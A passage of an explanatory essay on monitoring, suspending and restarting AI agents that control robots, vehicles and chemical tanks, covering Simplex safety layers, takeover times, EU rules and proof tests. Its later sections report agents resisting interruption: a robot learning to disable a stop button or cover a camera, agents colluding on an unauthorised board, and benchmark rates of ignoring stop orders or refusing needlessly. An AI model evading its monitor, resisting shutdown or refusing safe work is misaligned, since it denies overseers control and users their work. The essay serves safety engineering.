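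The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, although the guarantee requires it to predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time. They acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle take the pendulum from inside the estimated recoverable set to a state from which the backup could not recover, but this never happened in their tests. They also had reason to think the true recoverable set was much larger than their estimate. The tests are therefore evidence that the design works on this pendulum, but they don't prove that it always will.

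The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 2 metres wide. Here, the monitor used three zones based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. It limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The researchers chose the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

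In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The monitor repeatedly limited the speed, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. However, they had made the side zones small to avoid false stops, reasoning that the network could not exceed 1 metre per second. The attack removed that limit, and one successful run does not show that the side zones are large enough at higher speeds.

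### When the safety layer uses the agent's perception

A backup controller can brake for an obstacle only if it receives data about it. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a safety layer has its own obstacle detector, which applies geometric rules to lidar data instead of using machine learning. This detector provably detects every obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be to guarantee detection, which limits how fast the car can safely drive. If the car's neural network misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. But the detector can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may also stop for something beside its lane.

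Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the accelerator. They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each combination of system and situation. In every run, they made the driving network behave as if the obstacle were not there.

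| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | Collision in every run | No collisions, 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 7 routes completed |

The lane data therefore prevented most of the false stops. When there was an obstacle in the lane, the car did not finish with either safety layer, because the test ended when the car stopped. Another feature reports the obstacle to the planning software so that the software can find a way around it. In a separate simulator, a different planner completed 29 of 39 routes with this feature.

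According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards forbid a safety layer from relying on machine-learning outputs that nobody can verify. They prove that the layer can use the lane data and still keep the original guarantee, which covers only failures of the network's obstacle detection. The proof requires that lane detection neither feeds the network's obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the safety layer used an output that also fed the detector, one fault could affect both the layer and the detector.

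The new safety layer becomes less useful if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. As an invented example, suppose that a lane fault alone causes an accident 10% of the time, and an uncorrected obstacle fault does so 90% of the time. If both occur, the risk with Perception Simplex is 10%, because its safety layer still stops the car for the obstacle. If the wrong lane data makes the new safety layer miss the danger half the time, the risk rises to about 50%, compared with 91% without any safety layer. The paper calls the increase in risk marginal, but lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, so one cause, such as glare, could make both fail.

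The guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee of a Simplex system is proved mathematically for a model of the equipment, and Hobbs and colleagues state that it no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from that model. In the worked example, the switch allowed the first acceleration with a margin of 4.5 centimetres, which small errors can use up. The table shows what happens if the backup brakes from that state, at 1.6 metres per second with 0.845 metres left.

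| Difference from the model | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 m | Stops 4.5 cm short |
| A dusty floor reduces braking from 2 to 1.8 m/s² | 0.87 m | Hits the obstacle at 0.3 m/s |
| The robot keeps accelerating during the handover | 0.89 m | Hits the obstacle at 0.4 m/s |
| The obstacle is 5 cm closer than the sensor reports | 0.80 m, with 0.795 m available | Hits the obstacle at 0.1 m/s |
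| The obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 2.24 m | Hits the person while moving at 1.3 m/s |

Designers can allow for such errors by assuming limits on them and checking the worst case. If the switch is designed for braking of 1.8 m/s² and a sensor error of 5 centimetres, it blocks the first acceleration, because the robot would need 0.92 metres. The guarantee holds as long as the real errors stay within those limits. Wider limits cover more situations but shrink the recoverable set, so the backup takes over more often. If the switch had to allow for any obstacle starting to walk towards the robot, it would block the acceleration even with 2 metres left.

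Checking a whole plan is harder because errors accumulate. When Mehmood and colleagues made the robots' speeds uncertain, the range of positions the robots could reach kept growing, because the stored plan did not correct for errors. An uncertainty of 0.1 metres per second in speed becomes an uncertainty of 30 centimetres in position after three seconds. The checker still needed only about 2 milliseconds to calculate these ranges for seven robots, but their equations of motion were simple.

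The sensing must also be reliable, and the backup's own actuators must work. Bansal and colleagues note that such proofs usually assume that the brakes work.

### Agents that issue tasks

The systems above check commands that take effect within seconds. But when an agent orders a robot to take a pallet to an upper shelf, that one command takes several minutes to carry out. In that time, the robot might pass many people, and nobody can list in advance every state it may reach. If the switch applied its rule to the whole task at once, it would have to refuse almost every task.

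A designer can instead place the switch below the agent, where it can check each motor command as the robot carries out the task. The backup can then brake before a collision, whatever the task. But this protects only against the hazards in the switch's model. If the model covers only collisions, the robot could still put a heavy pallet on a shelf too weak to hold it.

Zheng and colleagues propose a monitor that could also catch such errors. It would use an explicit description of the objects around the machine and how they relate to each other, which engineers could use to write a rule about shelves and weights. The agent would propose actions, but its authority to carry them out would depend on the monitor. The backup controller would not need to match the agent's abilities. It could, for example, brake, hover or abort the task. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.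 Zheng and colleagues also warn that a monitor can't check every property, because some depend on future events or on hidden physical conditions, such as a crack inside a shelf support.

Some tasks have a simple backup. Suppose the agent decides when to add an ingredient to a mixing tank. Each kilogram releases 2,000 kilojoules as it reacts, and the tank holds 500 kilograms of water at 60 °C that must stay below 80 °C. The backup can only close the ingredient's valve, so any ingredient already in the tank will keep reacting. Warming the water by 20 degrees takes about 41,900 kilojoules, so the tank can absorb the heat from 20 kilograms even if the cooling fails completely. The tank is therefore recoverable as long as it contains no more than 20 kilograms of unreacted ingredient. If 18 kilograms have yet to react and the agent requests 5 more, the gate should refuse, even though the temperature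 is still normal. This check requires a reliable estimate of how much ingredient has reacted, but not a prediction of the agent's later decisions.

When engineers know of no general backup, they could adapt Black-Box Simplex and require a fallback plan with every task. The agent could write this plan itself, because the safety proof depends on the checker rather than on the plan's source. The checker needs a model accurate enough to predict what the plan will do. Such models exist for braking robots and for many chemical processes, but not for a robot working in a crowded kitchen.

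In the hardest cases, there may be no safe plan. Suppose a robot is lifting a patient from a bed to a chair. Halfway through, letting go would injure the patient, and holding still is safe only briefly. Continuing or reversing the lift takes much the same skill as the agent has, and the patient may move in ways that no model predicts. Applied strictly, the switching rule would forbid the robot from starting the lift. The designer could change the equipment, for example by adding a sling that supports the patient at any height and a hand crank that lowers it. A trained attendant would then be the backup, and the robot should lift only while the attendant is close enough to reach the crank in time.

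## Who may suspend the agent, and when may it resume?

Whether a person or an automatic device should suspend an agent depends on how much time is available and what kind of judgement the decision needs. The attendant beside the patient lift can act as a backup because the sling holds the patient while the attendant reaches for the crank. Without the sling, the attendant would have about a second to notice the problem and take the patient's weight, which nobody could do reliably.

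*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection on the machine, because many collisions and losses of balance happen too quickly for people to react. People are better at resolving ambiguity, authorising unusual actions and choosing how to recover, when they have time to think. The table applies this division to the warehouse robot and the mixing tank.

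| Event | Time before harm | Who suspends | Who allows the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps in front of the robot | About a second | Safety controller | Safety controller, once the path is clear |
| The load shifts on the pallet | Seconds | Safety controller | A worker who has checked the load |
| The tank reaches 78 °C with its heater stuck at full power, and this batch must stay below 80 °C | 3.5 minutes | Safety thermometer and its cut-off switch | Shift engineer |
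| The agent requests an ingredient that is not in the recipe | No harm while the gate holds the command | Gate | Process engineer |
| The agent reports setpoint changes that are missing from the gate's log | Unknown, perhaps hours | Shift engineer | Engineer responsible for the agent |

Far more people should be able to stop a machine than restart it. A needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a premature restart can crush someone who is reaching into the machine. A warehouse might therefore let anyone press a robot's stop button but allow only trained staff to restart it. Some machines are dangerous without power, so a drone's stop button, for example, should make it land instead of cutting its motors. The agent may request its own suspension but should not be able to end one.

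### How well people supervise and take over

Automation that rarely fails is hard to supervise. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers work on a flight simulation in half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch the faults the system missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges did well in both conditions.

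A plant operator who has other work to do and supervises an agent that is nearly always right is working under close to the worst of these conditions. The operator in Tempe, who spent a third of the drive looking down, was too.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The 26 participants sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself at 70 mph and occasionally prompted them to take over in non-emergency conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, in which the car would travel about 800 metres.

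People generally respond faster in an emergency than these drivers, who had no reason to hurry. But after taking the wheel, a driver must also understand the traffic to complete the takeover. These drivers were also already in their seats, whereas the person responsible for a tank may be in another building. Designers should allow for slow responses, because a system that allows only the median time gives half of its operators too little.

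Requiring approval for every step can make supervision worse. If an agent sends 60 requests an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, one person would need two hours to check each hour's requests. They will probably fall behind, as Waymo's remote staff did in San Francisco, or start approving requests without reading them. It is better for the gate to apply fixed rules to routine commands and send a person only the few that need judgement.

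### What makes an intervention real

An operator needs information, training, access and time.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what a handover should communicate: the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. For the warehouse robot, the message could be: "Stopped in aisle 4 with a raised load. The load is slipping to the right. Task: deliver to shelf B. Right-hand scanner not working. You can lower the load or keep holding it. Battery will last 25 minutes." These facts should come from the sensors and the gate's log, because agents can misreport what they have done. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control information to be unambiguous and limited enough not to overload the operator.

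Training has to include running the equipment without the agent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend teaching staff how to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses, and what to do if the output is wrong.

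Suspending the agent requires both a stop control within reach and the authority to use it. Everyone involved also has to know who is in control. Otherwise, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, each party may expect the other to act. The survey recommends recording when authority changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took control.

Before operators can act, they need time to notice the alarm, reach the equipment and find out what is wrong. Suppose the tank holds a batch with a limit of 90 °C instead of 80 °C and has no automatic cut-off. If the system suspends the agent at 85 °C and leaves the heater at 10 kilowatts, the tank will reach that limit in 17 minutes. The engineer notices the alarm after 3 minutes, takes 5 to reach the tank and needs 7 to find the problem. That leaves 2 minutes to act, which a phone call could use up. If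 an automatic switch cuts the heater first, the engineer has about nine hours to decide what to do with the cooling batch before it starts to crystallise.

### Restarting step by step

A robot that paused for someone crossing its path can continue automatically, just as a backup controller can return control after a brief disturbance. A stop caused by a fault, an injury or unexplained behaviour needs a deliberate restart:

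1. **Find and remove the cause.** Anyone who has to enter the machine first isolates its energy. The Machinery Regulation requires isolators that people can lock if reconnection could endanger someone. Some circuits may stay connected, for example to hold up a part, but then the machine needs special protection for the operator.
2. **Reset by hand without causing motion.** The reset clears the fault and permits a start, and a separate command then starts the machine. European machinery law applies the same rule to emergency stops, so releasing the button must not restart the machine.
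3. **Compare the agent's remembered state with the real one.** Fresh measurements replace whatever the agent recorded before the suspension.
4. **Discard old commands.** They may be waiting at the gate, in the controller or in the agent's plan. Approvals given for the old situation expire too.
5. **Obtain clearance.** The person in charge confirms that everyone has left the danger area, and the people who fitted locks remove them.
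6. **Return authority by degrees.** The agent first proposes actions without carrying them out, then acts within tight limits, and regains its normal authority only if this goes well.

If the cause remains unknown, a successful reset shows only that the fault is absent at that moment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts, because repeated attempts can increase wear, cause delays and create more work for people.

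### A robot whose load changed during the hold

The warehouse robot is carrying twelve 30-kilogram crates, stacked in three side-by-side rows of four. The monitor holds it because someone is working in the aisle. During the hold, a colleague takes the crates in the left-hand row. Before the robot moves again, the system compares the agent's record with new measurements.

| Item | Agent's record | New measurement | Consequence |
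|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 360 kg, centred | 240 kg, 20 cm right of centre | Slow driving until someone restacks it |
| Aisle ahead | Clear | A trolley 6 m away | New route |
| Destination | Free | Occupied | New destination |
| Robot's position | Aisle 4 | Aisle 4 | None |

The agent's next command was to take a left-hand bend with a radius of 0.9 metres at 1.5 metres per second, which produces a sideways acceleration of 1.5²/0.9 = 2.5 m/s². Suppose the robot's wheels are 60 centimetres apart and the combined centre of gravity of the robot and its load is about 90 centimetres above the floor. With a centred load, the robot would stay upright up to about 3.3 m/s². The missing crates have moved the centre of gravity 10 centimetres to the right, which reduces the limit to about 2.2 m/s². If the robot resumed with this command, it would tip over in a bend that was safe before the hold.

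The gate can block commands issued before a hold by numbering each period of authority. For example, if commands from before the hold carry the number 17, the gate accepts only number 18 after the restart. This also blocks an old command that arrives late over a slow network. The system has to empty the controller's own queue separately, because commands in it have already passed the gate.

A language-model agent can also have old information in its memory of the task. This memory is usually text, and it still describes twelve crates. If the system only adds a correction, the model has two conflicting descriptions and may use the wrong one. It is safer to start a new session with the goal, the new measurements and a short account of the interruption.

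The weight sensor would not have detected a swap between crates that weighed the same but had different contents. The system should therefore scan the labels again or ask a person whether anyone has touched the load.

The agent proposes a new plan while the robot stands still, and the monitor checks the plan against the new measurements. The robot then drives at 0.3 metres per second to a bay where a worker restacks the crates. It returns to normal speed only after another check of the load. If the load shifts again, a technician should find out why before the robot tries again.

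The tank's conventional controller needs a similar check. Many controllers add up the difference between the setpoint and the measured temperature over time to correct small, persistent errors. If the heater is disconnected for an hour while the tank cools, this sum can grow large. The controller may then keep the heater at full power well after the tank has passed its setpoint. Engineers prevent this by limiting or resetting the sum during the suspension.

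### What interruptions can teach a learning agent

A suspension can also affect an agent's later behaviour if the agent learns from it. An agent rewarded for finishing its task may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a post by the AI safety research institute MIRI, introduces a paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on this problem.

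Suppose a robot learns by trial and error which of two aisles to use. It earns 10 points for a delivery through the short aisle and 8 for one through the long aisle. On half of the trips through the short aisle, a worker sends the robot back from the midpoint, and it earns nothing. Trips through the short aisle then average 5 points, so the robot may learn to avoid it. If covering the worker's camera prevents the interruptions, the robot may learn to do that instead, because it would earn 10 points on every trip through the short aisle.

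Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns. Its behaviour must still approach what would be best if nobody interrupted it, even as the probability that an interruption takes effect rises towards 1.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the total future reward, *Q*, of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

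`Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)`

`Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)`

Here, *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *γ* is the weight given to later rewards, which is 1 in this example. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, *a′*, whatever the robot does next. At the midpoint, driving on is worth 10 points and turning back is worth 0, so Q-learning values the short aisle at 10 despite the interruptions. Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the robot actually takes, *a_next*. The worker chooses that action half the time, so Sarsa values the short aisle at 5 and the robot learns to avoid it.

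The fix for Sarsa is to replace the worker's choice in the formula with the action the robot would have chosen by itself. The value of the short aisle then returns to 10, apart from any effect of the robot's random exploration.

These results require the agent to keep trying every action often enough to learn its value. If the worker interrupted every trip, the robot would never learn what lies beyond the midpoint. In the proof, some interruptions therefore fail during learning. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a real machine, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator.

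The training data must also record the action the robot carried out. If a gate turns the robot back but the data still lists "drive on" with a reward of zero, Q-learning will give driving on a value of only 5 points. The robot will then avoid the short aisle too.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback, because the agent doesn't learn caution from interruptions. If the worker sent the robot back because the short aisle is dangerous, the robot will keep trying to use it. The designer has to make the reward account for the danger or block the aisle at the gate.

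The theorem applies only loosely to present language-model agents. Most don't update their models while they work, so a stop has no lasting effect on the agent unless it saves a note about it. Developers may later train a model on records of its work, but they mostly use methods other than Q-learning or Sarsa, and often score a whole task at once. If they score an interrupted task as a failure, the short aisle again earns 5 points on average, and training can favour avoiding the monitor. Leaving interrupted tasks out of the training data would reduce this pressure, but would also remove examples of what the agent did wrong.

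Even a safely interruptible agent needs a stop mechanism outside its control, because a language model may resist being stopped even if it did not learn to do so from interruptions.

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or reverse their output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

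This wording suits physical equipment because it covers reaching a safe state as well as halting. But the article sets no response time, does not define a safe state, and does not require the stop to work independently of the agent. Its duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

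- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

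For infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, the Act covers AI used as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Calling an agent an "energy optimiser" would therefore not exempt it if its mistakes could injure people.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the group of products to which Article 14 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and several other parts of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Those parts do not include Article 26, which obliges organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The new machinery rules might therefore require a good stop button without requiring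 a trained person to use it, although workplace-safety law may require one.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises manufacturers on machine safety. The regulation adds a *supervisory function* for autonomous mobile machines such as the warehouse robot. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, says a supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. Computer&AUTOMATION's *Forced to act* says the function must also be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position.

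Some monitors will also need an independent assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. A machine-learning system that detects people and stops the robot could belong to this group, while an agent that only picks routes probably would not.

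Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available, but the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. Until those standards exist, manufacturers may use relevant AI Act standards to show compliance.

### Voluntary guidance for industrial plants

The joint guidance that CISA published in December 2025 is more specific about industrial plants, but it is only advice. Agencies from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, contributed to it. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

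According to the guidance, every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before the process switches back. They should also update their existing safety and emergency plans to cover the new ways the AI can fail and include instructions for bypassing or replacing it.

All actions under the guidance are voluntary, but a plant owner can use a contract to make some of its advice binding on a supplier. That advice includes specifying when AI features can be switched off and giving the operator control over the switch.

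## How can one show that a stop will work?

A stop mechanism may go unused for years, and many of its faults stay hidden until someone needs it. For example, the safety thermometer cuts the tank's heater through a relay. If the relay fails open, the heater goes off and a worker soon notices. But if its contacts weld together, the tank heats and cools as usual until the temperature passes the limit and the heater stays on. Engineers call this a *dangerous undetected failure*, because it removes the protection without giving any sign.

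They look for such failures with a *proof test*, in which a technician makes the protection act on purpose and repairs whatever has failed. On the tank, the technician could warm the thermometer in a separate bath and check that the heater's current drops to zero.

### The probability of failure on demand

Suppose the thermometer and relay together develop one dangerous undetected failure per million hours on average. Call this rate *λ* and the time between proof tests *T*. Just after a thorough test, the probability that the protection has failed is zero. It then grows steadily to about *λT* just before the next test, so the average is about half of that:

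`PFDavg ≈ λ·T/2`

*PFDavg* is the *average probability of failure on demand*, where a demand is any moment when the protection has to act. With yearly tests, *T* is 8,760 hours and *PFDavg* is 0.0044, or one failure in about 230 demands. With a test every five years, it is 0.022, or one in about 46.

The standard IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four *safety integrity levels*. It uses the average probability of dangerous failure on demand for protection needed at most once a year, and the hourly rate of dangerous failures for protection needed more often.

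| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's protection falls in the level 2 range if it is tested yearly and in the level 1 range if it is tested every five years. The probability alone does not determine the level, which under the standard also depends on the quality of the design work and the amount of redundancy.

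An agent can lower the level without affecting the relay. Suppose the tank used to overheat once in ten years. With yearly tests, it would overheat while the protection was broken about once in 2,300 years. If an agent now drives the temperature to the limit once a month, a welded relay will lead to an accident within about a month, usually long before the next test. Accidents then happen almost as often as the relay fails, which is once in 114 years. The same hardware now has to act more than once a year, so its level depends on its hourly failure rate, and a rate of 10⁻⁶ puts it in level 1.

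A full proof test often interrupts production, so some plants test their shut-off valves partially. The valve moves part of the way and returns, which shows that it isn't stuck. Suppose a valve has the same failure rate as the relay, a monthly partial test finds 60% of its dangerous failures, and a full closure every five years finds the rest:

`0.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 730/2 + 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ × 43,800/2 ≈ 0.009`

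That is less than half the figure without partial tests, 0.022, and just within level 2. But a partial test can't show that the valve closes completely. It can also shut the plant down by accident, which is why many operators leave their partial-test equipment unused.

Electronics can test themselves far more often. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor module has more than 22,000 mechanisms for detecting faults in its chip and can test its own logic and memory for hidden faults. These tests reduce undetected failures in the computer, but they can't detect wear in the brakes it controls.

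### Mistakes that a proof test misses

The formula suits parts that break at random, such as relays. A technician can find the broken relay and replace it with a working one. But a design error is in every copy of the product from the first day. Proof tests reveal it only if they recreate the conditions that trigger it, and replacing the part installs the same error.

Like design errors, the mistakes of a learned monitor don't become rarer when the equipment is tested more often. Suppose a camera and a neural network watch for leaks from the tank, and the network misses 5% of them. With yearly tests, the electronics fail on another 0.44% of demands, so the monitor misses about 5.4% of leaks in total. Monthly tests would reduce the electronics' share to 0.04%, but the total would only fall to about 5.0%.

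Safety standards deal with design errors mainly through requirements on how engineers work. The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft revision of IEC 61508, Part 2 (IEC, 2025) calls for measures to avoid and control such errors during specification, development, integration and operation. These measures help prevent errors but don't establish how likely it is that one remains.

Deliberate interference is harder still to express as a failure rate. IEC includes malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leaves other requirements against them to separate security standards. An agent that looks for a way around its gate should be classed with those threats, because it doesn't fail at random times and can keep trying until a command gets through.

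### When two layers share a weakness

A second layer of protection helps less than it seems to if the same cause can disable both. Suppose the warehouse robot's agent overlooks one person in 100, and so does its monitor. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect both to overlook one person in 10,000. The correct rule is:

`P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)`

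If the agent and the monitor use the same camera, and a dirty lens causes half of each one's errors, they will both overlook at least one person in 200. That is fifty times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate error rates.

Low sun can still dazzle two cameras at once, even if they don't share a lens. Suppose this happens 2% of the time, and each camera then misses half of the people in front of it. At other times, each misses only one in 1,000. Each camera misses about 1.1% of people overall, so multiplying the two rates would suggest that both miss the same person one time in 8,300. They actually do so about one time in 200, as before, because nearly all the joint misses happen while the sun is low. A light curtain would be a better second layer, since it works differently and low sun is less likely to disable it and the camera together.

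Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. They can also come from a power supply that feeds both layers, a technician who makes the same mistake when setting both thermometers, or a language model that serves as both the agent and its judge. Similarly, the San Francisco blackout left hundreds of Waymo's cars facing dark traffic lights at once.

### What 300 successful stops prove

Suppose engineers order the robot to stop 300 times, and it stops correctly every time. If its true probability of failure were 1%, the chance of such a perfect record would be:

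`0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049`

If a stop failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be just under 5%. Engineers who see none in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* at that confidence level. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The engineers would then need 473 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%.

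Testing alone is impractical for the higher levels. To support a claim that the probability of failure is at most 0.001, the upper end of level 3, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours. The upper end of level 4 would take ten times as many trials, or more than three months of continuous testing. Engineers therefore combine trials of the whole system with failure data for its parts.

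The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If 290 of the 300 stops took place on a dry floor and 10 on a wet one, the limit for a wet floor is 26%. Repeating exactly the same stop might reveal worn brakes, but a software error would probably appear in all 300 trials or in none. Speed, load, floor and lighting should vary in the trials roughly as they do in use, with extra trials for rare conditions that are especially dangerous.

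An agent makes it harder to decide what counts as the same conditions. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe several ways in which ordinary software testing fits agents poorly. The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions, and failures often arise from how the model, its memory and its tools work together, even when each part passes its own tests. Behaviour can also change later, as the memory fills up or the developer updates the model. This last problem has received the least attention. Of the 262 papers on validation that they classified, 105 mainly concern how agents behave, and only 14 concern whether evidence stays valid over time. (These are counts of papers, and Mirto and colleagues did not assess their quality.)

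The stop mechanism can avoid much of this problem if it doesn't depend on the agent. Engineers can then test it with the worst commands the gate could let through, instead of the commands a particular model tends to send. Like the safety proof for a backup controller, those results remain valid after a model update.

### Deliberate faults

Ordinary trials rarely include a broken sensor or a lost signal, so engineers cause such faults on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. For example, Bansal and colleagues made a driving network ignore an obstacle, and Nesti and colleagues doubled a rover's speed commands. The table lists faults for the two imaginary machines, with the response that would pass each test.

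| Injected fault | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| The radio link fails while the robot is driving | The robot brakes when its permission to move expires, and stays still when the link returns |
| The camera keeps sending the same old image | The monitor stops renewing the permission, because it has no new data |
| A clamp holds the heater's relay closed | The current sensor reveals the fault, and a second switch cuts the power |
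| A command from before a hold arrives late | The gate rejects it |

Fault injection shows how the system responds to faults that engineers thought to test. It doesn't give an overall failure rate, because those faults aren't a random sample of what occurs in real use.

Some faults are too dangerous to cause on a real machine. Engineers can test for these in a *hardware-in-the-loop* trial, which connects the real controller and relay to a computer that simulates the rest of the tank. The simulated tank can overheat hundreds of times in one night without heating any methanol. The trial can reveal wiring mistakes, software errors and slow responses in the real controller, but it can't reveal deposits on the real thermometer, because the simulator supplies the temperature readings. The last trials should use the complete machine, with water in place of methanol or a dummy in place of a person.

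### Telling a group of agents to stand down

The Homeland Security Newswire opinion piece *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The piece argues for drills with the whole group, because separate tests can miss what agents do together. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were research systems with reduced safeguards and controlled no machinery.

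The proposal is sensible, but the piece gives no results from any drill. Its test is also incomplete for agents that run equipment, because the equipment can keep carrying out an agent's last command after the agent has stopped. A drill in the warehouse should also check that every robot reaches a safe state and that no other agent takes over a suspended agent's task or sends its commands.

If each of twenty robots has a 1% chance of ignoring a stop order, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one keeps moving is 18%. A shared fault could prevent the order from reaching any of them. The drill should take place during a busy shift, without warning the staff who will answer the robots' requests for help, partly to reveal whether those requests pile up unanswered.

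### Do agents stop when someone tells them to?

A stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but an agent that cooperates is less likely to look for a way around it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 67 scenarios in which somebody interrupts the agent's work. The scenarios include warehouse transport, laboratory automation, drone inspection and irrigation. People wrote seven scenarios, and GPT-5.4 generated the rest.

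In each scenario, a person or a monitoring system orders the agent to stop, pause or wait for review before a pending operation. The agent has simulated tools for pausing, cancelling and saving its progress, and others for carrying on. Another language model then plays a user who urges the agent to continue, for example because the job is nearly finished. This user may keep urging for up to four turns but may not claim that anyone has lifted the stop. The agent fails if it continues or resumes without clearance, including when it says that it has paused but keeps working.

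The study tested each model twice in every scenario, once telling it that it was trusted to work independently and once warning it not to exceed its authority, for a total of 134 runs per model. The middle column below uses the verdicts of the language model Llama 4 Maverick, one of the study's four judges. The right-hand column shows the share of runs in which the agent refused or stopped even though it could have continued safely. It comes from a separate analysis of all 16 types of risk in the study.

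| Model | Failed to respect an interruption | Stopped or refused needlessly (all risk types) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 24.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.7% | 9.8% |
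| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 25.9% |

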